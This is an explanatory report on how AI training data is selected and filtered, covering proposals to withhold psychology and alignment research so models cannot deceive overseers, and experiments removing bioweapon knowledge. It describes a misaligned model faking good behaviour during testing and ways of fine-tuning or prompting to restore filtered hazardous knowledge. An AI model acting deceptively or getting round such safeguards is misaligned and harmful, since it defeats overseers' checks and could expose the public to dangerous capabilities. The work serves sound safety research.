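# Choosing the training data of general AI systems, and what the choice does to safety and interpretability

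## How training data is chosen and how its effects are measured

A general AI system, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, is software that learned its abilities from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Its core is a model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit a body of data called the corpus. The corpus therefore determines much of the information the model can provide and much of how it behaves, and developers have to decide what goes into it.

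### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as weeks or months of exposure to billions or trillions of examples, which give the model a broad base of information. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent, using worked examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset.

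Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out. In practice it means a shorter training run on a chosen mix of data, usually with more code, mathematics and instructions than web data contains. Some papers call it annealing, because the developer makes smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters as the run proceeds.

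The Allen Institute for AI published the data for every training stage of its Olmo 3 models, which shows how much the stages differ in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining, and another 50 or 100 billion on a mix rich in long documents. A token is the unit a model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of a word. Post-training used about 45 billion tokens, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). Developers therefore choose when to use a dataset as well as whether to use it. A small collection may make no difference among six trillion tokens, and the Olmo team holds such collections back for midtraining.

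### What the model learns from, in symbols

During pretraining a language model does one thing: it predicts the next token. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training lowers the average. Nothing in the formula separates true text from false or harmless text from harmful, so an insult on a forum counts as much, token for token, as a proof. At this stage the developer's influence runs mostly through which texts enter the sum, and how often.

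The "how often" is a set of mixture weights. Split the corpus into $n$ sources and give source $i$ a weight $w_i$, with no weight negative and all of them adding up to 1. The quantity that training lowers is then

$$L(\theta; w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, L_i(\theta)$$

with $L_i$ the average loss on source $i$. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey, set the problem out in this way. In a run of $R$ tokens, source $i$ supplies $w_i R$ of them. These are the weights for Olmo 3. Dividing the tokens in the mix by the tokens available gives the average number of passes over each source.

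| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Weight | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% | 4.5 |
| Papers in LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% | 2.4 |
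| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |

A developer can give a rare source a large weight only by repeating its data, and *LinMix* (2026) notes that repetition brings diminishing returns after a few passes. The Olmo team capped repetition at roughly four to seven passes.

Developers compare data mixes on small models because testing each mix at full size would take a separate pretraining run. The Olmo team trained many 30-million-parameter models, each on a different mix, and fitted a regression that predicts task scores from each source's share of the mix. They then used the regression to find the mix with the best predicted average score. In a test on one-billion-parameter models, the resulting web mix improved the average, but scores fell slightly on 13 of 54 tasks. Which mix counts as best depends on which tasks the developer measures.

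### What a developer can do with a text

The most common decision about training data is to remove some of it, and most removal has nothing to do with safety. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents. They cut spam, adult sites, text in languages other than English, garbled pages and duplicates, which left 9.7 billion documents, about 4% of the original set. In safety experiments, an "unfiltered" model is one whose training data was not filtered for the subject under study, but that data has still been through a general cleaning that discarded most of the web.

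A developer can also relabel or rewrite a text instead of removing it. Relabelling adds a marker to, say, toxic passages, so that the model learns to associate the style with the marker. Rewriting changes the text itself. For Olmo 3, the language model Qwen3 rewrote mathematical web pages into 5.6 billion tokens of cleaner exposition.

Upsampling raises a text's share of the training mix. The Olmo team upsampled higher-quality pages within each topic. In one of their illustrations, the worst 40% of pages are removed and the best 5% appear seven times.

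Developers also use synthetic documents, which one model writes for another to train on. To improve Olmo 3's mathematics, the team took 7,500 existing problems, generated 100 similar ones from each, and added generated solutions. Sources that the team labels synthetic make up about 57% of the midtraining mix. The same technique can produce text that conveys opinions or character as easily as mathematics, so later sections return to it.

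Finally, a developer can add another modality, or kind of data, such as images, audio or video. The network learns from it alongside the text. The section on multimodal pretraining gives the amounts used.

### How a filter works

A safety filter has to find a small quantity of text on one subject among hundreds of millions of documents without using much compute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter for text related to biological weapons. They first had a language model extract terms characteristic of the subject from 24,453 documents about it. The list had about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's web page on the project, also titled *Deep Ignorance*. A program searched every document for these terms and kept those with fewer than two, about 92% of the pretraining corpus, without further checks. The rest could go on to a classifier, a small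 language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. The classifier estimates the probability that a text is about the unwanted subject, and the filter removes texts that score above a threshold.

The word search takes almost no computation. The classifier handled only about one document in twelve, so it used just 0.83% as much computation as training did. But a harmful document that contains none of the listed words never reaches the classifier.

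Two numbers describe how well a filter does. Recall is the share of the harmful documents that it removes. Precision is the share of the removed documents that really are harmful. Take a corpus of 1,000,000 documents of which 1,000 are harmful, and a classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
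| Left in | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |

Recall is 95%, and precision is 950 out of 10,940, or 8.7%. Precision is low even though the classifier is accurate, because harmless documents outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. The 1% of harmless documents that it wrongly flags therefore outnumber the harmful documents that it correctly flags by about ten to one.

Losing 1% of a corpus to false positives would matter little if the lost documents were random. But false positives tend to cluster around the subject being filtered, so a filter against biological weapons also removes some ordinary virology. Measuring the classifier can't show whether the 50 harmful documents left in are enough for a model to learn from, so researchers have to train a model and test it.

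Papers often combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one score, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, which depends on how common harmful documents are in the test set. The classifier in the example scores 0.16 on its corpus, but on a test set in which half the documents are harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of 99% and an $F_1$ of 0.97. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports an $F_1$ of 0.94 for a classifier of medical documents, tested on a collection of educational web pages chosen partly because it contains plenty of biomedical text. A similar score should not be expected for a much rarer subject.

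The developer sets the classifier's threshold, and a lower one raises recall but lowers precision. Rathi and Radford argue for a low threshold when the classifier is poor, because even a crude filter removes proportionally more of the forget domain (the subject the model should not learn) than of the retain domain (the subjects it should keep). They also found that more aggressive filtering lowered performance in all domains.

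### What it means to understand a model

Understanding a model here means being able to say what it represents internally, what reasoning it writes down, or which documents led to a behaviour. Training data can affect each of these.

While a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with that many dimensions and look for features, which are directions in the space that stand for recognisable concepts, such as medicine or the French language. A model can use more concepts than it has dimensions, so it represents them with features that overlap, which is called superposition. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap causes little confusion because any one passage involves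 few concepts. However, a single number takes part in many unrelated concepts, so nobody can identify a concept from that number alone. How often a concept appears in the corpus may affect how cleanly the model separates it from others, which is covered in the section on toxic text.

A probe is the simplest way around this. The researcher records the model's internal activity on examples with and without a concept, then fits a simple classifier to separate the two. Using probes, Rathi and Radford found that models trained on filtered data could still tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as the unfiltered model. But a probe can only detect a concept that someone thought to look for, and its success shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

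A sparse autoencoder needs no such list of concepts. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. People or language models then have to work out what each feature represents. Rathi and Radford took an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, made for Google's Gemma 2 9B, and had language models describe the features and pick out the medical ones. They kept 600, ranging from general references to health to research on a single drug. They used these features to label tokens and trained their data filter on the labels, so a tool for interpreting one model helped choose the training data for another. For the full corpus they switched to a probe, because running the autoencoder over everything would have taken too much compute. They also cite evidence that probes are better at plain classification.

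Written reasoning is much easier to inspect. Before they answer, many current systems produce a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that anyone can read. But those steps are also outputs, and they may not match the computation that produced the answer. Their style comes partly from the training data. Examples of step-by-step thinking, many generated by other companies' models, make up about 8% of Olmo 3's midtraining tokens.

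Tracing a model's behaviour back to training documents requires access to the corpus, which most developers keep private. With access, a researcher can search for passages that resemble an output. A more ambitious method estimates a document's influence, which is how much the probability of an output would change if the document had counted for more or less in training. These estimates are approximate, and finding out for certain requires retraining the model without the document.

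### The matched comparison and its price

The best evidence available on what data does comes from matched comparisons, in which a model is trained again with only the data changed. Two models from different companies differ in architecture, size, training settings and post-training as well as in their corpora, and any of these could cause a difference in behaviour. If two models differ only in their data, any gap between them must come from the data or from chance. Chance has to be considered because benchmark scores are noisy and a large experiment often has the budget for only one run per corpus.

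Matching training runs is harder than it sounds, because removing text from a corpus leaves fewer tokens to train on unless something replaces it. O'Brien and colleagues ran their filtered models' training for slightly more than one full pass over the data, so that every model was trained on 550 billion tokens. Such an experiment always measures the effect of a text compared with whatever replaced it.

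A design that takes less compute starts from one pretrained model and varies only the data in the last part of training. To judge a candidate dataset, the Olmo team typically trained on 5 billion tokens of it plus 5 billion of web text, and compared the result with training on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. In this comparison, multiple-choice questions made from Reddit threads raised scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 3 points. The team's mathematics figures use a weaker baseline, the model before any extra training. Pages rewritten by Qwen3 raised scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 27.4 points over this baseline, but other training might have produced some of that gain too.

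Even a well-controlled result may not hold for another model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of Olmo 3's long-document mix in a different model, with the optimiser and the number of steps held constant. Adding the mix lowered scores on a long-context benchmark by 2 to 3 percentage points at every length measured, although Olmo 3's developers had reported gains from it. The effect of a dataset seems to depend on the model and on what else is in the corpus.

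The main obstacle to matched comparisons is money. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the original 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think at $2.75 million, for about 56 days on 1,024 processors. A matched comparison at that size would mean paying for pretraining at least twice. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers will be reluctant to build a second one just to measure the effect of a few million documents.

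So most such experiments use far smaller models. O'Brien and colleagues used models with 6.9 billion parameters and trained them only until the unfiltered one correctly answered half the questions on a four-option test of hazardous biology. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models of that size had no dangerous capability to detect, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in. Only their largest models did well enough on multiple-choice tests to show whether filtering had any effect.

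One partial remedy is to train models of several sizes and extrapolate the trend. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew. They warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents the filter misses. A run at 1.8 billion parameters cannot rule that out.

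## Proposals to keep human psychology and AI research out of the data

A filter against biological weapons is meant to stop malicious users from getting dangerous information out of a model. Several researchers have also proposed withholding information that could help the model itself deceive its developers. To deceive them, the model would need to know how people think, when it was being tested, or how developers look for deception, and it could learn all of this from an ordinary corpus. Four such proposals appeared between 2019 and 2023, all of them essays that argue for the idea without testing it.

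### Systems without human models

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) made the broadest case for excluding such data in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They use "human model" to mean anything a system learns about human preferences, approval or reasoning. Most methods for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, rely on human models because nobody can write out everything people value. Developers instead have the system learn it from human ratings or behaviour.

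People sometimes approve of things they wouldn't want if they had more time and information. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an advanced system that designs a city's mass transit network. Its developers test it on invented cities, and the designs look sensible and come with good supporting arguments. If the system has no model of people, it can't aim for their approval, so a design that looks good probably is good. But if it does model people, a design may look good because the system has learned what they like to see.

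Bayes' rule shows the size of the effect. Let $G$ mean that a design is good and $L$ that it looks good to the people checking it. Then

$$P(G \mid L) = \frac{P(L \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(L \mid G)\,P(G) + P(L \mid \text{not } G)\,P(\text{not } G)}$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 10% of the designs are good, and that the checkers approve 90% of the good designs and 5% of the bad ones. Two-thirds of the approved designs are then good. If the system has learned what checkers like, so that they approve 60% of the bad designs, the share drops to one in seven, even though the checkers are as careful as before. A system that understands people might also produce better designs, which would offset some of this. In this example, 57% of its designs would have to be good, up from 10%, for two-thirds of the approved designs to be good again.

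Kumar and Garrabrant call this a loss of independent audits, and compare it to preparing for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject. They admit that leaving out human models doesn't solve the problem completely, because developers who reject bad designs and then adjust the system are also slowly selecting for designs that fool them. But this selection happens only when somebody debugs the system, whereas training on human approval applies it all the time.

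Kumar and Garrabrant's second argument is that mistakes in building a system could be more dangerous if it has learned about people. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of the objective, a system that has learned to solve abstract puzzles will do badly at them, while one that has learned what people value might pursue the opposite. Knowledge of psychology would also help a faulty system predict what its overseers will miss, and Kumar and Garrabrant think a system that models people is close in design to one that manipulates them.

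Kumar and Garrabrant's example of safer training is a virtual environment generated by a program, which they contrast with text and video made by people. They don't list texts to delete, but almost nothing in a corpus like Olmo 3's would meet that standard. Even mathematical web pages contain evidence of how people argue and what they find confusing, and Kumar and Garrabrant point out that a puzzle carries information about whoever designed it. They also concede that it's hard to make good use of a system that knows nothing about what people want, and they don't claim that their arguments are decisive. They do think a developer should decide early whether to model humans, because they believe it's worth doing very well or not at all.

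### STEM AI and the cost of human oversight

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, described a more specific version in 2020. Developers would train his proposed STEM AI only on problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and use interpretability tools to check that it wasn't modelling anything else. Without detailed models of human behaviour, the AI would be much less able to deceive people.

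Hubinger thought a system limited to problems such as protein folding could still bring great economic and medical benefits. But he didn't think limiting the subject was enough to make AI safe, because a system that considers only engineering could build another without that limit. He also expected the most capable STEM systems to develop goals that conflict with human interests, unless developers found a separate way to prevent it. And a system that can't reason about people can't help to align other systems with them. STEM AI might therefore make advanced AI easier to build without making it safer.

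By 2021, when Garrabrant discussed the question with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, his main reason for avoiding human models had become interpretability. He thought that after twenty years of serious work, researchers might be able to look inside a very capable model and tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether a model was thinking about people to help them or to manipulate them. If a model is not supposed to think about people at all, its overseers only have to detect whether it does. With the tools described earlier, a probe that detects thoughts about people should be much easier to build than one that detects manipulation.

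Shah replied that avoiding human models would rule out much of the human oversight that could make a system safe. Developers can reward a system for its results alone, such as a valid proof, or they can have people judge the steps that led to those results. Judging the steps gives some protection against a system that reaches good answers by dangerous reasoning. However, the judgements contain information about the people who make them, and the system will learn it. Garrabrant had raised this point himself, and Shah accepted it during the conversation. Garrabrant wanted more work on systems without human models because few people were doing any, whereas Shah thought that an approach with human oversight was at least a hundred times more likely to work.

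Shah also argued that how much a system learns about people depends more on its task than on the method of feedback. He guessed that judging the steps might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he said he had made up, but would add only about 1% in a system for sales or marketing. So he was happy to steer AI towards physics and away from marketing, whatever the training method. He expected the protection to fail for extremely capable systems. A system with goals of its own would probably seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the people around it, and it could learn quickly.

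The two men agreed that narrow systems can do without human models. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins, and Go programs have learned by playing against themselves. But Shah doubted that a system could learn to reason in general without human data, since learning from people is so much easier. Developers of general systems have trained them on human data. Olmo 3's corpus, for example, draws heavily on the web.

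### Simulated worlds without modern knowledge

An AI system that can tell it is being tested may behave well only during the test. Jacob Cannell, in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), proposed to prevent this by controlling everything the system learns. His agents would grow up among other agents in a simulated world, which he calls a simbox, and the developers would watch whether they used their growing abilities to help the others or to dominate them.

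Under this proposal, developers would withhold nearly everything discovered since antiquity. The agents would live in a simulated historical or fantasy world and have no words for computation or simulation. Magic would replace technology, so that developers could still see how an inventive agent handles the equivalent of a nuclear weapon. Very little information would pass between the simulation and the outside world, in some cases only a test score.

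Cannell would also keep out religions in which a god judges people's conduct and rewards them after death. An agent that believed in such a judgement would have a selfish reason to behave well, so the developers couldn't tell whether it was altruistic. He considers this a bigger challenge than stopping agents from hacking their way out. Ignorance is also hard to maintain. People repeatedly concluded that life is a test long before computers existed, and an intelligent agent might do the same. One commenter suggested that such an agent could behave well for a very long time in case it was being tested.

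Developers would censor the training data only while testing a design. Once the design passed, they would train it again on modern knowledge, so Cannell estimates that the proposal would ideally add only one training run. This assumes that an agent's good behaviour comes from its design and will survive a complete change of training data. But behaviour also depends on the data, and the final run would use data that none of the tests had covered.

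Since the agents couldn't read the internet, Cannell proposed that they learn from experience. Each would get about 20 years of it, compressed perhaps a hundredfold by running many copies in parallel, in worlds that at first need not be much more complex than the video game Minecraft. He told a sceptical commenter to forget about language models for the moment. However, today's general systems are built on language models, which have already been trained on text about computers, simulations and the testing of AI by the time anyone tests them. Of the models built from language data, those trained only on old text, which have their own section, are the closest to Cannell's agents.

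### Removing research on AI

In 2023 the AI researcher Beren Millidge made a proposal that would leave most of an ordinary corpus in place. He considered a misaligned model that behaves well in training and testing in order to be released, and listed what it would have to know:

- that it is an AI model whose goals differ from its developers' goals, and that they would probably shut it down if they found out;
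- how training works, and something about its own architecture;
- how to tell a test from real use;
- what behaviour its overseers want to see;
- that interpretability tools exist, and roughly how they work.

A model could gather most of this from the internet, but Millidge argued that it couldn't infer it from a small or irrelevant body of data. The model would also have to succeed on its first attempt. He therefore proposed removing documents about the internal workings of AI models and about methods for aligning them or catching misaligned ones. The crude version deletes the websites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which carry much of the discussion of alignment, along with the machine-learning papers on arXiv, a public archive of research papers. He guessed that this would remove about 80% of the material. Some authors already add a "canary string" to their posts, a distinctive sequence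 of characters that marks the page for developers to leave out, but this depends on each author adding one.

The main objection is that many researchers hope to use AI to speed up alignment research, and a model trained without the field's literature would be a poor assistant. To address this, Millidge proposed that developers pretrain without the literature, test the model for safety, and only then fine-tune it on alignment research under close watch. They would never show any model the exact test protocols. This helps, but the model would be tested before it learned about the countermeasures, so the results might not hold after fine-tuning.

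Another objection is that removing this data could make models less capable. The forums are a tiny part of a corpus of trillions of tokens, so Millidge would be surprised if losing them did much damage. He didn't say the same of machine-learning papers, which are high-quality text and might improve a model's general abilities, but he was willing to accept some loss. In case the loss proved too great, he suggested having language models write plausible but subtly wrong alignment research, and training on that. This would be meant to mislead a misaligned model, though an honest model would presumably repeat the same errors to its users.

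A filter on pretraining data also can't control what a model learns afterwards. Post-training turns the model into an AI assistant and rewards the behaviour its overseers want, which covers two items on Millidge's list at least in part. Developers also train on a great deal of synthetic text, written by models that were presumably trained on web text about AI. Filtering can't change what an existing model was trained on, so a developer would have to pretrain a new one. A later section covers experiments on how much difference it makes to filter or add text about AI.

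### Whether a model can infer what is missing

Millidge accepted that a very capable model might infer some of the removed material from what was left. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested a simple form of this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They call the ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is inductive because the model has to combine many observations, and out-of-context because it saw them only in training, not in the prompt.

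The experimenter picks a hidden fact $z$ and generates training documents that depend on $z$ without stating it. The experimenter then fine-tunes the model on these documents and asks it questions of a quite different kind, which it can answer reliably only if it has worked out $z$.

In one task, the hidden facts were the identities of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers gave each city a meaningless name, such as City 50337, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of its distance and direction from known cities. A city 16,900 km from Sydney could be anywhere on a large circle. A second distance narrows the location to at most two points, where the circles cross, and a third is usually enough to tell which is right, provided that one knows where the reference cities are. To make the task harder, the researchers used only reference cities at least 2,000 km away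 and added noise to the distances.

They fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, each on 25,225 examples, or 5,045 per hidden city. When asked which city a code name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. The models also assigned 57% probability to the correct local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. The fine-tuning data did not mention food or name the cities, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning.

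Two checks support the claim that the models learned the hidden fact during fine-tuning. For most questions, the researchers swapped in another code name and measured how often a model gave the same answer. The models did consistently better with the right name. The researchers also put up to 200 of the examples directly into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 that hadn't been fine-tuned on them, again without written reasoning, and it essentially failed on the city task. So the fine-tuned models probably weren't working out the city from memorised distances when asked.

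The other tasks gave more uneven results:

| Task | What the model trained on | What it could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single flips of biased coins | Poor accuracy overall, but the probabilities it gave separated a 70% coin from an 80% coin in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 runs |
| Functions | Pairs of inputs and outputs | Write out most simple functions, such as $x + 14$, but it struggled with more complex ones |
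| Mixture of functions | Outputs from two unnamed functions | Identify the pair more often than the baseline, but poorly |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Give the correct hidden values 80% probability on average |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. This suggests that more capable models are better at this, though the two models may differ in more than size. Both are now several generations old.

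Checking documents one at a time is therefore not enough to censor a fact. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues built judges each document by itself. A filter of that kind, set to remove any mention of what City 50337 is, would pass all 5,045 statements about it, because none of them contains the answer. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of a dangerous biological fact that developers have deleted everywhere, but that ordinary descriptions of laboratory procedures still hint at.

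It's less clear how much this undermines the four proposals. GPT-3.5's training data already included facts about Paris, so the model only had to infer that a new label referred to the city. That is easier than arriving at an idea absent from the training data, which an agent in a simbox would have to do to suspect a simulation. The clues were also concentrated in a dataset made for the experiment, whereas in pretraining they would be scattered among trillions of unrelated tokens. Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to make inferences complex enough to matter for safety. The result is stronger evidence against a filter that removes a conclusion but leaves its premises than against one that removes a whole field.

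Other experiments show that models apply facts from training in new situations. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a model on statements that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. The model then replied in German when prompted as Pangolin. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to pick the risky option in a series of choices, and in some cases the models then described themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models use facts stated in earlier training data to draw inferences about procedural data. If this extends to safety testing, a model that had read a description of a test might recognise the test when it came up. Millidge wanted to keep this kind of knowledge out of the training data.

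## Removing dangerous biology from language models and protein models

Filters for biological weapons knowledge are more developed than the proposals to keep psychology or alignment research out of training data. Several teams have built such filters, trained models on the remaining data, and then tried to restore the missing knowledge.

Whether someone can restore the removed biology knowledge matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen what users ask and what the model answers. Once the parameters are public, users can leave out those checks, and the developer can't recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to twelve months, so an ability that a company restricts today may soon be available without those checks.

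Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but this leaves the knowledge in the parameters. O'Brien and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that are still there, and that a little more fine-tuning brings them back. Safeguards added after pretraining have typically failed within a few hundred steps of further training, where a step is one adjustment of the parameters on a small batch of text. A safeguard's tamper resistance is the amount of further training it survives. Filtering the training data is meant to leave no knowledge for an attacker to bring back, so that they would have to teach the model the subject from the beginning.

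### The Deep Ignorance models

Researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford wrote *Deep Ignorance*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then annealed them on another 50 billion tokens. They compared a model trained on unfiltered data with two trained on filtered data. The two filters combined the word list and the classifier described earlier in different ways.

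| Model | Documents removed from pretraining | Documents removed from annealing |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | None |
| Weak filter | 8.42%, by word list alone | 4.96%, by word list and classifier |
| Strong filter | 8.42%, by word list alone | 9.36%, by word list alone |

Even the weak filter is broad, because the researchers preferred losing some ordinary biology to missing hazardous text. For the weak version, they replaced the documents removed from the annealing data with ones that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared. A member of the team later wrote that replacing the removed documents with general biology prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

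To measure what the models had learned, the team used WMDP-Bio, the four-option test mentioned earlier. Experts wrote it to cover knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself, so a score on it is only a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A model can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team made two stricter versions. The first drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868 questions. The second has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options together. Instead, the team measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable one as its choice.

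The filtered models did no better than chance on the version without visible options and scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version. The team found no apparent loss on general tests outside biology, which covered 53 MMLU subjects, everyday physical reasoning and passage completion. They warn that removing so much data could still change a model's behaviour in ways that standard tests don't cover.

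They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on text about an unwanted subject and keeps it steady on other text. Circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge slightly better on the multiple-choice version, and filtering did slightly better on the other version. So if nobody tampers with the model, filtering has no clear advantage over circuit breaking, which developers can apply to an existing model.

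### Fine-tuning the filtered models

The advantage appeared when the researchers attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the hazardous biology documents they had used to build the word list. Two passes over these documents covered 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps. The team reports that the filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times longer than the best post-training safeguards did.

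Companies routinely fine-tune open models on their own documents, so the team repeated the procedure with Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The contrast was even sharper, because circuit breaking quickly stopped working while the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions didn't change. This is good evidence that circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge, while the filtered models had never acquired it.

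Stephen Casper, one of the two lead authors, said in a statement from the University of Oxford (2025) that because the unwanted knowledge was gone from the start, the model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. That claim is stronger than the experiment supports. The attack lasted 10,000 steps because of the size of the document collection, so the experiment did not measure how much further training the model could withstand. The researchers say in their paper that this is not very much in absolute terms. The attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training run, and anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost.

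O'Brien and colleagues put more weight on the difficulty of finding good data to fine-tune on. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and those contain fairly harmless material. To put together a dangerous collection, an attacker would need someone with rarer expertise. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this could cost tens of thousands of dollars, but say nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to how well it works.

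In another attack, the researchers directly disturbed the filtered models' internal activity. The models then did surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions, but not on the version without visible options. The researchers suspect that the disturbance brought out general tricks for multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if the user supplies it. To test this, the team had Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering had removed facts about one subject, but the models could still read and reason.

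This is a serious gap now that AI agents search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it too, so the model adds little. That may be true of a plain fact, but a capable model could also explain what it found and combine it with other results, which a novice would struggle to do.

Circuit breaking protects against supplied facts because it interferes with the model's processing of the subject, wherever the information comes from. The two methods fail in different places:

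| Attempt to get at the knowledge | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on hazardous biology | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails far sooner |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles | Scores don't change | Fails quickly |
| Showing the model similar questions with their answers | Some protection | More protection |
| Putting the source text in the prompt | Little or no protection | Resists |
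| Fine-tuning, then putting the source text in the prompt | Little or no protection | Little or no protection |

The team therefore recommends using both. The combined models resisted worked examples and internal disturbance better than models with filtering alone, and did about as well on the other tests. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then put the source text in the prompt. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do this.

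The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its model private. The company could give trusted biologists a database of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else, so one filtered model would serve both groups.

### False facts, and habits that filters don't remove

Millidge had suggested training models on plausible but wrong alignment research to mislead them. O'Brien and colleagues tried the equivalent for biology. They had Claude rewrite the hazardous documents, once with subtle errors and once with drastic ones, and mixed the results into the annealing data. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better, and that the errors, invented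 separately for each document, didn't teach the models a coherent false belief.

Filtering has also worked less well against bad behaviour than against knowledge. When other researchers removed toxic or generally harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones (see the section on toxic text). O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering works better on scientific facts because they are precise and appear in a small share of documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't state them. Rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests requires no precise knowledge, so a model can pick it up from other text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as effective against "some undesired capabilities", but lists cost, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality as difficulties.

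### Anthropic's filter

Anthropic tested its own filter in the same month that *Deep Ignorance* came out. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) targeted text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared several kinds of classifier, from a simple search for the names of hazardous things to a large language model that classified each document using written rules.

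The team had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so it generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce harmless texts, and a version without refusal training answered WMDP questions to produce harmful ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules scored an $F_1$ of 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned for the job scored 0.94. Running Sonnet over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the team built its filters around the small classifier.

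They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of documents in each. On WMDP questions, where guessing scores 25%, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. Anthropic's researchers express this as the share of above-chance performance that survives filtering:

$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

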